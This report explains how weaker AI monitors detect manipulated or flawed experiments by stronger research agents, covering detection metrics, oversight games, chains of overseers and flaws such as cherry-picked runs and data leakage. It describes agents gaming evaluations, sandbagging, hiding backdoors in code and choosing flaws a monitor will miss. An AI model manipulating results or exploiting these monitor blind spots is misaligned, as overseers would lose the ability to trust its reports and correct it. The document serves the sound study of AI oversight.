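# How well weaker AI monitors catch flawed or manipulated experiments by stronger research agents

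## Research agents, their monitors and how detection is measured

A research agent is an AI system that plans, codes, runs and reports experiments with little human help. AI companies now use such agents in their own research, and people cannot read everything the agents produce. A second model, called a monitor, therefore does part of the checking. It reads an agent's work and scores how likely it is to be flawed or manipulated. The monitor is often less capable than the agent, so it may miss what the agent got wrong or hid. Researchers have begun to measure how often that happens.

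### From question to report

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether removing near-duplicate documents from the training data makes a small language model more accurate. The research agent plans the experiment by picking a model to train, a data set, a baseline (the ordinary version the new one has to beat) and a metric (the number that will count as the result). It writes or edits the code, starts the training runs, reads the logs, fixes whatever crashed and tries again. Once the runs finish, it computes the metric, decides which runs to include in the results table and writes a report with a conclusion.

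The researcher may read only the agent's report and not the trajectory, which is the ordered record of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool outputs. A tool call is a command that the agent issues to a computer, such as an instruction to run a script. An experimental manipulation is a choice or edit at any step in the trajectory that makes the reported result misstate what the experiment showed, whether or not anyone intended it.

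In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published data on how much AI research such agents now do in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. On a scale devised by the research institute Epoch AI, leading means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

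These figures are Anthropic's own and rest on ratings by its own models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records of July 2026, had Claude study how much AI contributed to each, and had a separate Claude model assign the level of automation. There is less outside evidence. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, reviewed internal data and interviewed staff. It concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most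 informative. In CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, researchers at a policy centre at Georgetown University judged that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. None of these figures measures whether the agents' experiments are sound.

### What a monitor receives and returns

In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) used a very simple setup. They asked six off-the-shelf models to identify which of 5,021 model outputs, drawn from six public data sets, cheated on the task. Each monitor received the task prompt followed by the text of the agent's messages and tool calls, in their original order. It returned some reasoning and an estimate, from 0 to 100, of the probability that the output was a cheat. It could not open files or run code, so when a cheat depended on how the grading program worked, the monitor could take this into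 account only if the transcript showed how the program worked.

Other arrangements differ in what the monitor reads and when. Some monitors also see the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. Some read each action before it takes effect, while others read the finished trajectory. A monitor's scaffolding is the procedure around it, such as repeated readings, excerpts or grouped comparison. Unlike a deterministic check, which is a test run by ordinary code that gives the same verdict each time, a monitor may score the same transcript differently on a second reading.

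The most obvious reason to use a weaker model as the monitor is cost. Trajectories are long, and a monitor as expensive as the agent could add a lot to the cost of every experiment. Speed also matters when the monitor must approve an action before it goes ahead, because the agent has to wait. Anthropic's monitor usually answers within seconds.

The remaining reason is trust. A trusted monitor is one that its developers have good reason to believe will not mislead them, and it is usually a less capable model. If developers doubt a new model enough to want its work checked, they have the same reason to doubt a second copy of it. An older or smaller model may lack the skill to plan and carry out a deception, and its developers have had longer to study it. But the same lack of skill may leave it unable to follow the experiment. A low price does not make a model trusted, and Quan and colleagues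 chose their six for a range of designs and prices, not for trustworthiness. None of the six ranks among the strongest models of late 2026, so the results at least concern the kind of model that a developer might afford to run on everything.

### Detection rate, false-alarm rate and AUROC

To turn a monitor's scores into decisions, someone must set a threshold, and the monitor flags every run that scores at or above it. In a hypothetical batch of 200 runs, 20 are manipulated and 180 are sound, and a monitor scores each run from 0 to 100.

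| Threshold | Manipulated runs flagged (of 20) | Detection rate | Sound runs flagged (of 180) | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 8 | 40% | 2 | 1% |
| 50 | 14 | 70% | 9 | 5% |
| 30 | 18 | 90% | 36 | 20% |

The detection rate, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of manipulated runs that the monitor flags. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of sound runs that it flags. Lowering the threshold from 50 to 30 catches four more manipulated runs but adds 27 false alarms. At a threshold of 80, the monitor flags ten runs, eight of them correctly, and misses twelve manipulated runs. The monitor is the same in every row and only the threshold changes, so a detection rate means little without its false-alarm rate. Where manipulation is rarer than in this batch, false alarms outnumber correct flags at stricter thresholds too.

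Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, can hide the trade-off between catching manipulated runs and avoiding false alarms. A monitor that never flagged anything would judge 180 of the 200 runs correctly, an accuracy of 90%. At a threshold of 30, the monitor in the table catches 18 of the 20 manipulated runs but judges only 162 of the 200 runs correctly (81%).

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes detection across all thresholds in one number. It is the chance that the monitor scores a random manipulated run above a random sound one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The batch contains 20 × 180 = 3,600 such pairs. The thresholds in the table divide the scores into four bands. A pair counts as 1 if the manipulated run is in a higher band than the sound one, and as 0.5 if both are in the same band. The totals for manipulated runs in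 each band, from the top down, are 1,432 + 1,047 + 630 + 144 = 3,253. Dividing by 3,600 gives an AUROC of about 0.90.

A respectable AUROC can go with a badly placed threshold. In the tests by Quan and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano had an AUROC of 0.817, yet at a threshold of 50 it flagged 35.3% of the clean outputs, because its scores ran high across the board. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast tied at 0.960, with false-alarm rates of 2.2% and 9.4% at that same threshold. (Grok's provider withdrew it before it had read one of the six data sets, so the comparison is loose.)

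Pooling data sets can also distort the AUROC, because a monitor gets credit for telling an easy cheat in one data set from an easy clean answer in another. Calculating the AUROC for each data set and then averaging lowers the figure for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash from 0.962 to 0.943 and raises GPT-5 Nano's from 0.817 to 0.857.

Small samples also make detection rates imprecise. With only 20 manipulated runs, each run changes the measured rate by five percentage points, and a measured rate of 70% is compatible with a true rate from about 48% to 85% (a 95% interval).

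### Honest error, reward hacking and deliberate manipulation

Experimental manipulation is defined by its effect on the result, whatever the cause. Suppose an agent reports that its classifier is 94% accurate, but the true figure on unseen data is 80%, and the gap arises because test examples got into the training data. This could be an honest error, in which the agent merged two files without checking them for overlap. It could be reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing the task the measure stands for. Here, the agent was told to reach 90% and trained on the test file because it found that this raised the score. Or it could be deliberate manipulation, in which the agent wants the reader to believe something false, perhaps that a safety technique works, and arranges the overlap to look like a mistake.

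An honest error, reward hacking and deliberate manipulation could all produce the same final table in the report, but the trajectories would probably differ. An honest error comes with no suspicious remark or odd command, so the monitor has to understand the code well enough to see the overlap. Reward hacking often involves an act with no innocent purpose, such as opening the answer file, which a reader with modest technical knowledge can notice. An agent that manipulates deliberately can choose a flaw that the monitor is likely to miss, so a detection rate measured on accidents or crude cheating may be far too optimistic for such an agent. A rate measured on accidents can also be too pessimistic, because an agent that writes its plan into its chain of thought may be easier to catch than one that made a mistake.

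Even within reward hacking, a monitor's accuracy on one type of hack does not carry over well to another. Four of the six monitors that Quan and colleagues tested were at least 98% accurate on reward tampering, such as when a model had replaced a checking function with one that always passes. The same four were only 54% to 72% accurate when a model had interfered with the test environment, such as by altering a timeout. The environment subset has at most 43 examples, so these figures are rough. GPT-5 Nano showed the opposite pattern, with 58% accuracy on tampering and 79% on the environment cases.

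The four stronger monitors did worse on MALT and TRACE, two data sets that contain long records of agents using tools. MALT includes research tasks. Accuracy was 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points lower than on the other data sets, and detection rates were 24.7 to 28.4 points lower. The data sets differ in length, format, the mix of cheats and how people labelled them, so the comparison cannot identify the cause. The researchers also left out 153 outputs because their transcripts exceeded 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the transcript of a real experiment can easily be longer than that.

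Quan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on five of the six data sets at a time and tested it on the one left out. Training improved its performance on five of the six, but on School of Reward Hacks, a collection of short tasks whose prompts name a measure that is easy to game, its AUROC fell from 0.869 to 0.729. If a monitor trained on some kinds of reward hacking can get worse at detecting others, there is little reason to assume that it will do well on honest errors or deliberate manipulation. Quan and colleagues list tests against agents that try to evade the monitor as future work.

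### Measuring the capability gap

The capability gap is the difference in ability between agent and monitor, measured on a stated set of tasks. The choice of tasks matters because the available measures can give different results.

Model size is the crudest of these measures. It counts parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and works tolerably well within one family of models. But developers often keep the count secret, and size doesn't reflect what a model learned in later stages of training. Perplexity has a similar weakness with later training. It reflects how well a model predicts the next token of text held back from its training, and lower is better. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argues for comparing models this way. He gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models.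 In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. He infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after the initial stage. Judged by perplexity, a GPT-4 monitor would be almost as capable as the GPT-5.2 agent it was checking, which hardly anyone who had used both would accept.

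Benchmark scores allow comparison across model families. METR, for instance, rates models by how long the tasks they can complete take human programmers. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-2 could complete tasks of about two seconds and GPT-5 tasks of around three hours. But a benchmark stops showing differences in ability once all the models do well on it. In CORE-Bench, a model has to rerun the code and data behind a published paper and confirm the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the success rate rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later.

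High benchmark scores may also be weak evidence that a model can do actual work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that capability benchmarks may not reflect how far AI has automated research. In a report of 17 November 2026 in *Our latest work*, Epoch AI described trying six models on its own work tasks. None of them, including the two that lead its index of benchmark results, met the standard it expects of an employee.

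The most direct way to measure the capability gap between agent and monitor is to have both models attempt the experiments that the monitor will later judge. If the agent completes 60% of them and the monitor's model completes 20%, the gap on those tasks is 40 percentage points. This method is expensive, and it needs tasks with a known right answer, which open-ended research seldom provides. It also doesn't establish how good a monitor the weaker model will be, because checking an experiment is a different task from running one. A model that couldn't design a training run may still notice that a number in the report contradicts the log.

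Most comparisons of monitors do not measure the gap in any of these ways. RH-Detect ran its six monitors on a fixed pool of outputs, so it can show which monitor is better but not how detection changes as agents improve. An experiment in METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) comes closer. One model reviewed the actions of agents working on software tasks to flag any that were also pursuing a second task, and METR plotted the monitor's accuracy against the relative strength of the two models.

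## How detection changes as the agent outgrows the monitor

To measure how detection depends on the capability gap, researchers have to vary the agent and the monitor separately on the same tasks. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) did this with 15 language models, but on problems with known answers rather than on research. The better a model was at solving the problems, the less often other models detected its errors.

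### Fifteen models as solvers and checkers

Fourteen of the 15 models were freely downloadable, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each model answered problems as a solver and judged the answers of all 15 solvers as a checker. The problems came from 12 public benchmarks. Of these problems, 2,347 were in mathematics (from school exercises to competition questions), 1,196 were multiple-choice questions on college subjects, and 901 required reasoning about a text or about graduate-level science.

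Each model attempted each problem 64 times, and its share of correct answers measured its ability. The capability gap between a solver and a checker was therefore measured on the same problems later used to test the checker. The checker received a problem and one solver's worked answer, but not the correct answer. It reasoned in writing before judging the solver's answer correct or incorrect.

In the paper, a "positive" is a correct answer, so the "true negative rate" is the detection rate, or the share of wrong answers that the checker rejects. The "true positive rate" is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, and the false-alarm rate is 100% minus that share.

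As a checker, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the mathematics errors made by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, but 17% of those made by Qwen3-32B. Detection fell similarly in all three subject areas and for nearly all the checkers. The checkers accepted most correct answers from every solver, usually more than 70%, and close to 100% from the strongest.

The checker, Qwen2.5-72B, has more than twice as many parameters as Qwen3-32B, but it is the older model and was weaker on at least one band of hard mathematics problems. It solved about 40% of them, while Qwen3-32B solved about 60%.

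Zhou and colleagues compared detection rates across solvers on the same set of problems. They used only problems that every solver got wrong at least once in its 64 attempts, and drew one wrong answer per problem from each solver. Without this restriction, a strong solver's errors would fall on harder problems, where anyone would struggle to spot them, because it gets the easier ones right.

The reason for the drop is less clear. As solvers improved, the checkers accepted a larger share of both correct and wrong answers. They may have become worse at telling the two apart, or more lenient towards answers that looked competent. A plain verdict reflects only one threshold, so it cannot distinguish these explanations, but numerical scores could, because they allow an AUROC to be calculated. The distinction matters because a developer can correct leniency by moving the threshold.

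A lower detection rate also doesn't necessarily mean more undetected errors, since stronger solvers make fewer errors. When the detection rate falls from 68% to 17%, the share of errors that go undetected rises from 32% to 83%. The number of undetected errors stays level if the stronger solver makes 32/83, or about 39%, as many errors as the weaker one. If it makes fewer than that, a person who relies on the checked answers is better off with the stronger solver. This argument applies only to unintentional errors. Deliberate manipulation need not become rarer as ability rises, and a capable agent may be able to do more of it.

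### Why a strong solver's errors are harder to see

Zhou and colleagues looked at individual wrong answers to find out what the checkers had missed. Weak solvers often contradicted themselves, which gave the checker a reason to reject the answer even if it could not solve the problem itself. Strong solvers tended to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason correctly from it, so the argument for the wrong answer was well organized and consistent.

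An invented problem shows the difference. How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or 5? Fifty are divisible by 2 and twenty by 5, but ten of these are divisible by both, so the answer is 60. A weak solver might write that 50 + 20 = 80, and any checker that can add will reject this. A stronger solver might write that 50 + 20 = 70. The arithmetic is right, so to find the error the checker has to notice that the solver didn't subtract the ten numbers it counted twice.

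To see whether the pattern held more widely, Zhou and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.1 mini, search 98,782 wrong answers for surface errors, meaning self-contradictions, basic mistakes of arithmetic or mathematical fact, and failures to reach a conclusion. The share of wrong answers containing such errors fell as solvers became more capable. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because GPT-4.1 mini was also acting as a checker and may have missed more of the stronger solvers' surface errors.

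The checkers also rejected some correct answers. Many of them solved the problem themselves and compared the solver's answer with their own. On hard problems the checker's own solution was often wrong, so it rejected correct answers that didn't match. Zhou and colleagues found this mistake in 39.1% of the cases where GPT-4o had rejected a correct answer to a hard problem. It explains many of the false alarms, but not the missed errors.

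A checker that gets a question wrong will accept a solver's wrong answer only if both chose the same one. Suppose a question has three options and the checker always picks one of the two wrong ones. It then rejects every correct answer. When the solver is also wrong, their answers match about half the time, and the checker accepts the error. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers it accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects, is (0% + 50%) / 2 = 25%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Zhou and colleagues give this as the reason checkers did worse than chance on some of the hardest reasoning questions, many of which had only three or four options.

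### How much a better checker helps

If strong solvers' errors are hard to see, the natural response is to use a more able checker. Across all problems, models that solved more were also better at checking, and the relationship was nearly linear. But the benefit of a more able checker varied with problem difficulty, which Zhou and colleagues measured as the solvers' average success rate.

| Problems | Average success rate of solvers | What happened as checkers became more able |
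|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10–30% | In mathematics, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65%. In the other two areas it hardly moved. |
| Medium | 40–50% | Balanced accuracy rose steadily. |
| Easy | 80–90% | Balanced accuracy rose steadily until checkers could solve about 90% of the problems themselves, then steeply. |

The levelling off on hard problems may only mean that none of these checkers was good enough. In the band where Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of problems and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, both had a balanced accuracy of around 70% as checkers. A model that solved nearly all of those problems might have done much better, but the study did not include one. Still, being able to solve a problem does not guarantee that a model will notice errors in someone else's solution. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved almost all of the easiest problems, yet their balanced accuracy as checkers on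 those problems differed by about ten percentage points.

Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B each discard the answers it judged wrong, then measured what share of the remaining answers were correct. GPT-4o's advantage over the smaller model shrank as the solvers became stronger, because both missed most of these solvers' errors. For strong solvers, checking by either model raised the share of correct answers by at most ten percentage points.

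Checking answers helped a weaker solver more than a stronger one. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Google's Gemma2-9B scored 10.3 percentage points below the larger Gemma2-27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap was 2.5 points. A developer who cannot find a good enough monitor for the latest agent might therefore do almost as well with an older agent whose errors the monitor can detect. This holds only for tasks the older agent can often complete, because a filter cannot supply a correct answer the solver never gave.

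Versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B that write out long reasoning before the verdict still missed more errors from stronger solvers. Unlike the ordinary checkers, though, they detected more errors when the problems were easier. Detection also fell as solvers got stronger when the checker was the much larger Qwen3-235B, and when the instructions were worded differently.

### Newer models and harder problems

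All 15 models are well behind those that now run experiments. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested stronger models, though still ones from 2025. The two studies share two authors, both at the software company Salesforce, so they are not fully independent. OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote step-by-step solutions to 80 recent olympiad problems, most of which asked for a proof or another open-ended answer. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in 200 of the solutions. They judged 58% of the steps correct, counting any step that depended on an earlier mistake as wrong.

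Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest of the three solvers, with only 4 entirely correct solutions out of 72. When the three models checked one another's work and their own, all of them found its errors the easiest to catch. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors were the hardest to catch, even for Gemini itself, although GPT-5 produced more entirely correct solutions. With only three solvers, the study can confirm little beyond the general trend that stronger solvers' errors are harder to catch.

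The checkers that did badly mostly failed by accepting almost everything. The rates at which each checker flagged wrong and correct steps can be worked out from averages that Pandit and colleagues published. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught about 79% of the wrong steps and flagged about 12% of the correct ones. Claude Sonnet 4 caught about 44% of the wrong steps. GPT-4.1, an earlier OpenAI model, caught about 14% and flagged only about 2% of the correct steps. A developer who looked only at the false-alarm rate would choose GPT-4.1, the worst detector of the three. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automated checking, also concludes that language models tend to accept the answers they check, though it notes exceptions.

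Pandit and colleagues found that when GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 checked their own solutions, they usually judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had got right as solvers. The researchers infer that a checker may not have to be as capable as the model it checks. However, a checker can match the solver's score without detecting any errors. If a solver gets 60% of its steps right, a checker that approves every step will agree with the human markers 60% of the time. The comparison shows that the models caught some of their own errors, but not that a weaker model could catch most of a stronger one's.

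The pattern is similar outside mathematics, with somewhat newer models. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested whether models could tell AI-generated pictures of legal evidence, such as receipts and damaged clothing, from real ones. Four models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, caught an average of 5.9% of the fakes made with Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image. They caught more than half of the fakes from only two of the image generators. The cause must be at least partly different, because a fake picture contains no chain of reasoning, but here too better generators left fewer clues for the checker.

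### Oversight as a contest

In the experiments on mathematics, no solver was trying to get an error past the checker. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied opponents that were. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and an adversary, had 14 models play the two roles against each other, and described the results with Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. Each model had one rating as an overseer and another as an adversary. If the adversary's rating exceeds the overseer's by D points, the overseer's chance of winning is

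P = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

When the ratings are equal, the exponent is 0 and the overseer wins half the time. When the adversary is 400 points ahead, the exponent is 1 and the overseer's chance of winning is 1/11, or 9.1%. That chance is 24% at a 200-point gap and 1/101, or about 1%, at 800 points. Each further 400 points multiplies the adversary's odds of winning by ten.

These ratings measure skill at one particular game. To relate them to general ability, Engels and colleagues used each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, as a measure of general ability. They proposed that skill at a game depends on general ability in three stages. Below some minimum, a model cannot play properly, and small gains in general ability make no difference. Above that minimum, skill rises linearly with general ability until the model plays as well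 as the game allows, after which further gains add nothing. The curve for overseers can differ from the curve for adversaries.

The first test of the idea used a simple counting game with a known winning strategy. Models wrote programs to play it, and the programs' ratings roughly followed the predicted curve, with some deviations among the less capable models.

If the monitor stays the same while agents improve, the change in its chance of winning depends on the slope of the adversary's curve. Suppose the monitor and agent start evenly matched in the game, and the agent then gains 400 points of general ability. If the slope is 0.5, the agent gains 200 points in the game, and the monitor's chance of winning falls from 50% to 24%. If the slope is 2, the agent gains 800 points and the chance falls to about 1%. If the agent is on a plateau, the chance stays at 50%. A widening capability gap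 therefore does not reduce detection by a fixed amount, and may not reduce it at all.

Engels and colleagues found examples of both in their four main games. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the adversary were 400 points ahead in general ability. The last column of the table converts each estimate into the rating difference that would give the same chance of success in a single contest.

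| Game | The overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success | Equivalent difference in game rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Read two opposing debaters and choose the right side | Better judges, but no better debaters | 51.7% | Overseer ahead by 12 |
| Mafia | Identify the one hostile player in a group | Better at both roles, overseers more so | 13.5% | Adversary ahead by 323 |
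| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | Better at both roles, adversaries more so | 10.0% | Adversary ahead by 382 |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | Better overseers, but no better adversaries | 9.4% | Adversary ahead by 394 |

The 9.4% for Wargames is close to the 9.1% that the formula gives at 400 points only by coincidence. The formula takes a difference in game ratings, whereas the estimates start from a difference in general ability, which the researchers converted into game ratings using the lines they had fitted for each game. They also assumed the best possible number of overseers working in a chain. The 51.7% for debate is only slightly above the 50% that a judge would get by guessing between the two sides.

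All four estimates also extrapolate beyond the data. The strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart on Chatbot Arena, so no pair had a gap of 400. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest adversaries won only about half their games against the weakest overseers. The 10% estimate comes from the adversaries' steeper line, and the researchers extended both lines without allowing for an upper plateau.

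Backdoor Code is the closest of the four games to checking an experiment. The adversary received a correct solution to a programming problem and had to alter it so that it still passed the ordinary tests but gave a wrong output for one chosen input. The overseer then read the program five times, and the majority verdict decided whether it had found the fault. Adversaries that could not produce a working backdoor in five tries lost automatically. The overseer's win rate is not a detection rate, because it includes these automatic wins. The game also included no clean programs, so an overseer that flagged everything would have won every time.

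These rules also explain most of the stronger adversaries' advantage. Those adversaries produced working backdoors more often, but their working backdoors escaped notice no more often than those of weaker models. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, found that unintended errors were harder to detect when they came from more capable models. The models of early 2025 may not yet have been good at concealment. Engels and colleagues remark that many of the backdoors were obvious to people, and that real attacks can spread across several files. The evidence that greater ability makes planted faults harder to detect is therefore weak, at least at that level of skill.

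### Chains of overseers

When a model is too strong for a trusted model to oversee directly, a chain of overseers with smaller gaps in capability might work. The trusted model oversees one that is slightly stronger. If this succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on up to the model that needs oversight. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain works is the product of the chances at each step.

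Whether a chain of overseers helps depends on whether the overseer or the adversary has the easier role. Suppose that game skill rises point for point with general ability, that overseers and adversaries of equal ability are evenly matched, and that the target is 400 Elo points above the first overseer. Splitting the gap into smaller steps then lowers the chance of success. A single step succeeds 9.1% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 24% of the time, and both succeed 5.8% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, all four succeed 1.7% of the time.

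If overseeing is so much easier that an overseer of equal ability has a 400-point lead in the game, a single step succeeds half the time, because the lead cancels out the gap in ability. With two steps, the overseer is 200 points ahead at each, wins each 76% of the time, and completes the chain 58% of the time. A third step lowers that slightly, to 56%. Engels and colleagues similarly concluded that chains can help when the game favours overseers, but that a single step appears to be best when it favours adversaries.

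The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, but a flaw that the first overseer misses could corrupt every step above it, as Engels and colleagues acknowledge. It also assumes that a model becomes trustworthy once an overseer has beaten it, which is a much larger assumption for research agents. Catching most of an agent's manipulated experiments does not make that agent a reliable judge of the next agent.

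### From problems and games to research work

The explanation for the drop in detection should partly apply to research as well. A weaker agent may report a number that contradicts its own table. A stronger agent will probably avoid such slips but still choose an unsuitable baseline at the start. A monitor that looks for inconsistencies will catch the contradictory number but miss the unsuitable baseline, because everything after that choice can be carried out correctly.

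But a research trajectory also contains evidence that the agent did not write. In a mathematical solution, the solver writes every line, so a consistent mistake leaves no trace outside the argument. An experiment produces logs, file listings and measurements, which can conflict with a report even when the report is internally consistent. However, a monitor cannot quickly work out its own answer the way the checkers in Zhou and colleagues' study often did, because doing so may take days of computing. The figures of 68% and 17% therefore don't show what rates to expect in research, even if the direction is the same.

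The results from the contest games transfer less well to research review. Mafia and Wargames involve persuasion and role-play, which have little in common with reading a training log. Debate resembles research review only where an agent argues for its own results. Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Subtly Sandbag* (2025) found, in preliminary work on such cases, that weaker judges were more easily swayed by misleading arguments.

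Some newer studies test monitors on research, but they have not varied the gap between agent and monitor as Zhou and colleagues did. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) describe a system that conducts scientific analyses and saves every step, and an "audit agent" that can inspect the record. When they inserted errors into these records, a single fixed auditor found them with an F1 score of 96.5%. (F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct.) Audit agents also found a real flaw, in which the system had gained access to test data while developing a model.

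The 96.5% is encouraging, but the researchers had inserted the errors, so they were not errors the research agent was inclined to make. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), a mathematical analysis of repeated checking, explains that a checker can be excellent at catching general errors and still have a blind spot for those a particular solver tends to make. A fair test therefore has to use that solver's own errors. If stronger agents make subtler errors, a test with planted errors could show a steady detection rate while the rate for the agents' own errors fell.

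*Automating ML for Science* (2026) tested auditors on agents' own behaviour. In a pilot study, agents doing machine-learning research had gamed their evaluations in five known cases. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reviewed all five cases and flagged every one. These auditors were among the strongest models available at the time, and the gaming was conspicuous, so the result does not show how well weak monitors would perform or how often subtle flaws would be caught. Five detections out of five are also compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 57% (the lower end of a 95% interval).

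Some monitoring failures seem to have little to do with ability. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) gave nine models a monitoring task that a 20-line program could perform at the theoretical optimum. The models fell 30 to 49 percentage points short of that, and the more capable ones were not detectably closer to it, though a sample of nine could miss a moderate relationship. The same models scored 99.7% and 100.0% once they were told what to compare, so they had been able to make the comparison but had not known it was the right one. A weak monitor of research may fail for the same reason, in which case a precise description of the flaw to look for could help it more than additional ability would.

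## Flawed baselines, data leakage and selective reporting

A machine-learning experiment can run without error messages, produce a consistent report and still support a false conclusion. The design may use a weak baseline or an easy benchmark, test examples may have influenced the training, or the agent may have run many trials and reported only the best one. None of these faults requires the agent to change the scoring code or invent a number.

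People made these mistakes long before AI agents did. *questionable practices ml*, an online list of dubious research habits, has names for many of them, such as "prompt nerfing" for giving the baseline model a poorly tuned prompt. A monitor needs different information to notice different mistakes, and some of it isn't in the agent's report.

### Weak baselines and easy benchmarks

Suppose an agent reports that its new training method reaches 82% accuracy and the baseline reaches 80%. The agent tried 30 learning rates for its own method (the learning rate controls how far each training step changes the model) but ran the baseline only once, at the default rate. With the same tuning, the baseline might also have reached 82%. The reported numbers are accurate, but they are weak evidence that the new method is better.

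A monitor with access to the logs can catch an under-tuned baseline by counting the settings the agent tried for the baseline and for the new method, which takes careful checking more than expertise. But if the agent copied both configurations from earlier work, the logs contain no tuning runs to count, and the monitor has to know roughly what a well-tuned baseline scores on similar data. A trusted monitor is often an older model, so its knowledge of typical scores may be out of date, although a developer could include recent figures in its instructions.

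Whether an agent chose favourable benchmarks is harder to judge from a report, because reports rarely mention the ones it did not use. The monitor needs information about which other benchmarks were available, how difficult they were and which suited the research question. Even then, the choice may have an innocent explanation, such as the cost of running a larger benchmark.

### The best of twenty runs

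Selective reporting can produce an apparent gain where none exists. For example, suppose a method and a baseline both have a true average accuracy of 80%. Because training involves chance, the scores of single runs vary around that average, here normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. An agent could make its method look better by reporting the best of 20 runs and comparing it with a single run of the baseline.

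The baseline's expected score is 80%, but the best of the 20 runs will usually be well above that. If Φ(z) is the chance that one run scores less than z points above the expected score, the chance that all 20 do is Φ(z)^20. For z = 1, Φ(z) is 0.841 and 0.841^20 is about 0.03, so the best run has about a 97% chance of beating the expected score by more than a point. It has about a 50% chance of beating it by more than 1.82 points. The mean difference is 1.87 points, so the expected false gain is about 1.9 points.

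The method will also appear to win about 95% of the time. All 21 runs are equally likely to score highest because they are equally good, and only one belongs to the baseline (20/21 = 95.2%). The gain grows slowly with the number of runs, from about 1.2 points for the best of 5 to 1.5 for the best of 10 and 2.5 for the best of 100.

If the baseline also got 20 runs and only its best score was reported, the false gain would disappear on average, but both scores would still be 1.9 points above a typical run's. Reporting the two averages would avoid both problems. A monitor that sees only the report cannot tell whether a score of 81.9% reflects luck or the method's typical performance. With complete logs, it only needs to count the runs and average their scores.

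Choosing between runs is a more serious problem when the agent bases the choice on test results. Researchers normally divide their data into a training set, a validation set for choosing between versions and a test set used once, at the end. If the agent picks the version with the best test score, that score is no longer a fair estimate of how it will do on new data. The monitor has to find out which scores the agent had seen when it chose, so it needs the order of events as well as the scores.

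### Data leakage

Data leakage occurs when information from the test data is used to build the model. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a running list updated in May 2024, covers 41 papers that found leakage in 30 fields. The errors affected 648 studies, some of which reached conclusions that were far too optimistic.

Some errors on the list are obvious from the code, such as having no separate test set. Others depend on the order of ordinary steps. For example, an agent might select the 20 genes most strongly associated with a disease across all its patients, and only then divide the patients into training and test sets. The score will be too high because the test patients' data was used to choose the genes. Each line of code is correct by itself, so to catch the error, a monitor has to understand why the selection should have come after the split.

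A monitor that reads only the code may miss a leak caused by related examples. For instance, if a data set has two scans of each patient and the agent randomly assigns individual scans to the training and test sets, many patients will appear in both. The monitor can detect this only if it has information, perhaps from the file names, about which scans come from the same patient. One review of molecular biology found such non-independent data in 42 of 59 papers.

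Leakage can also produce a score that looks ordinary. Suppose a model is 80% accurate on new examples and has memorized every example it saw in training. If a tenth of the test set leaked into the training data, its measured accuracy will be 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 100% = 82%. This false gain of 2 percentage points is about as large as the one from picking the best of 20 runs.

### Flattering metrics and impossible numbers

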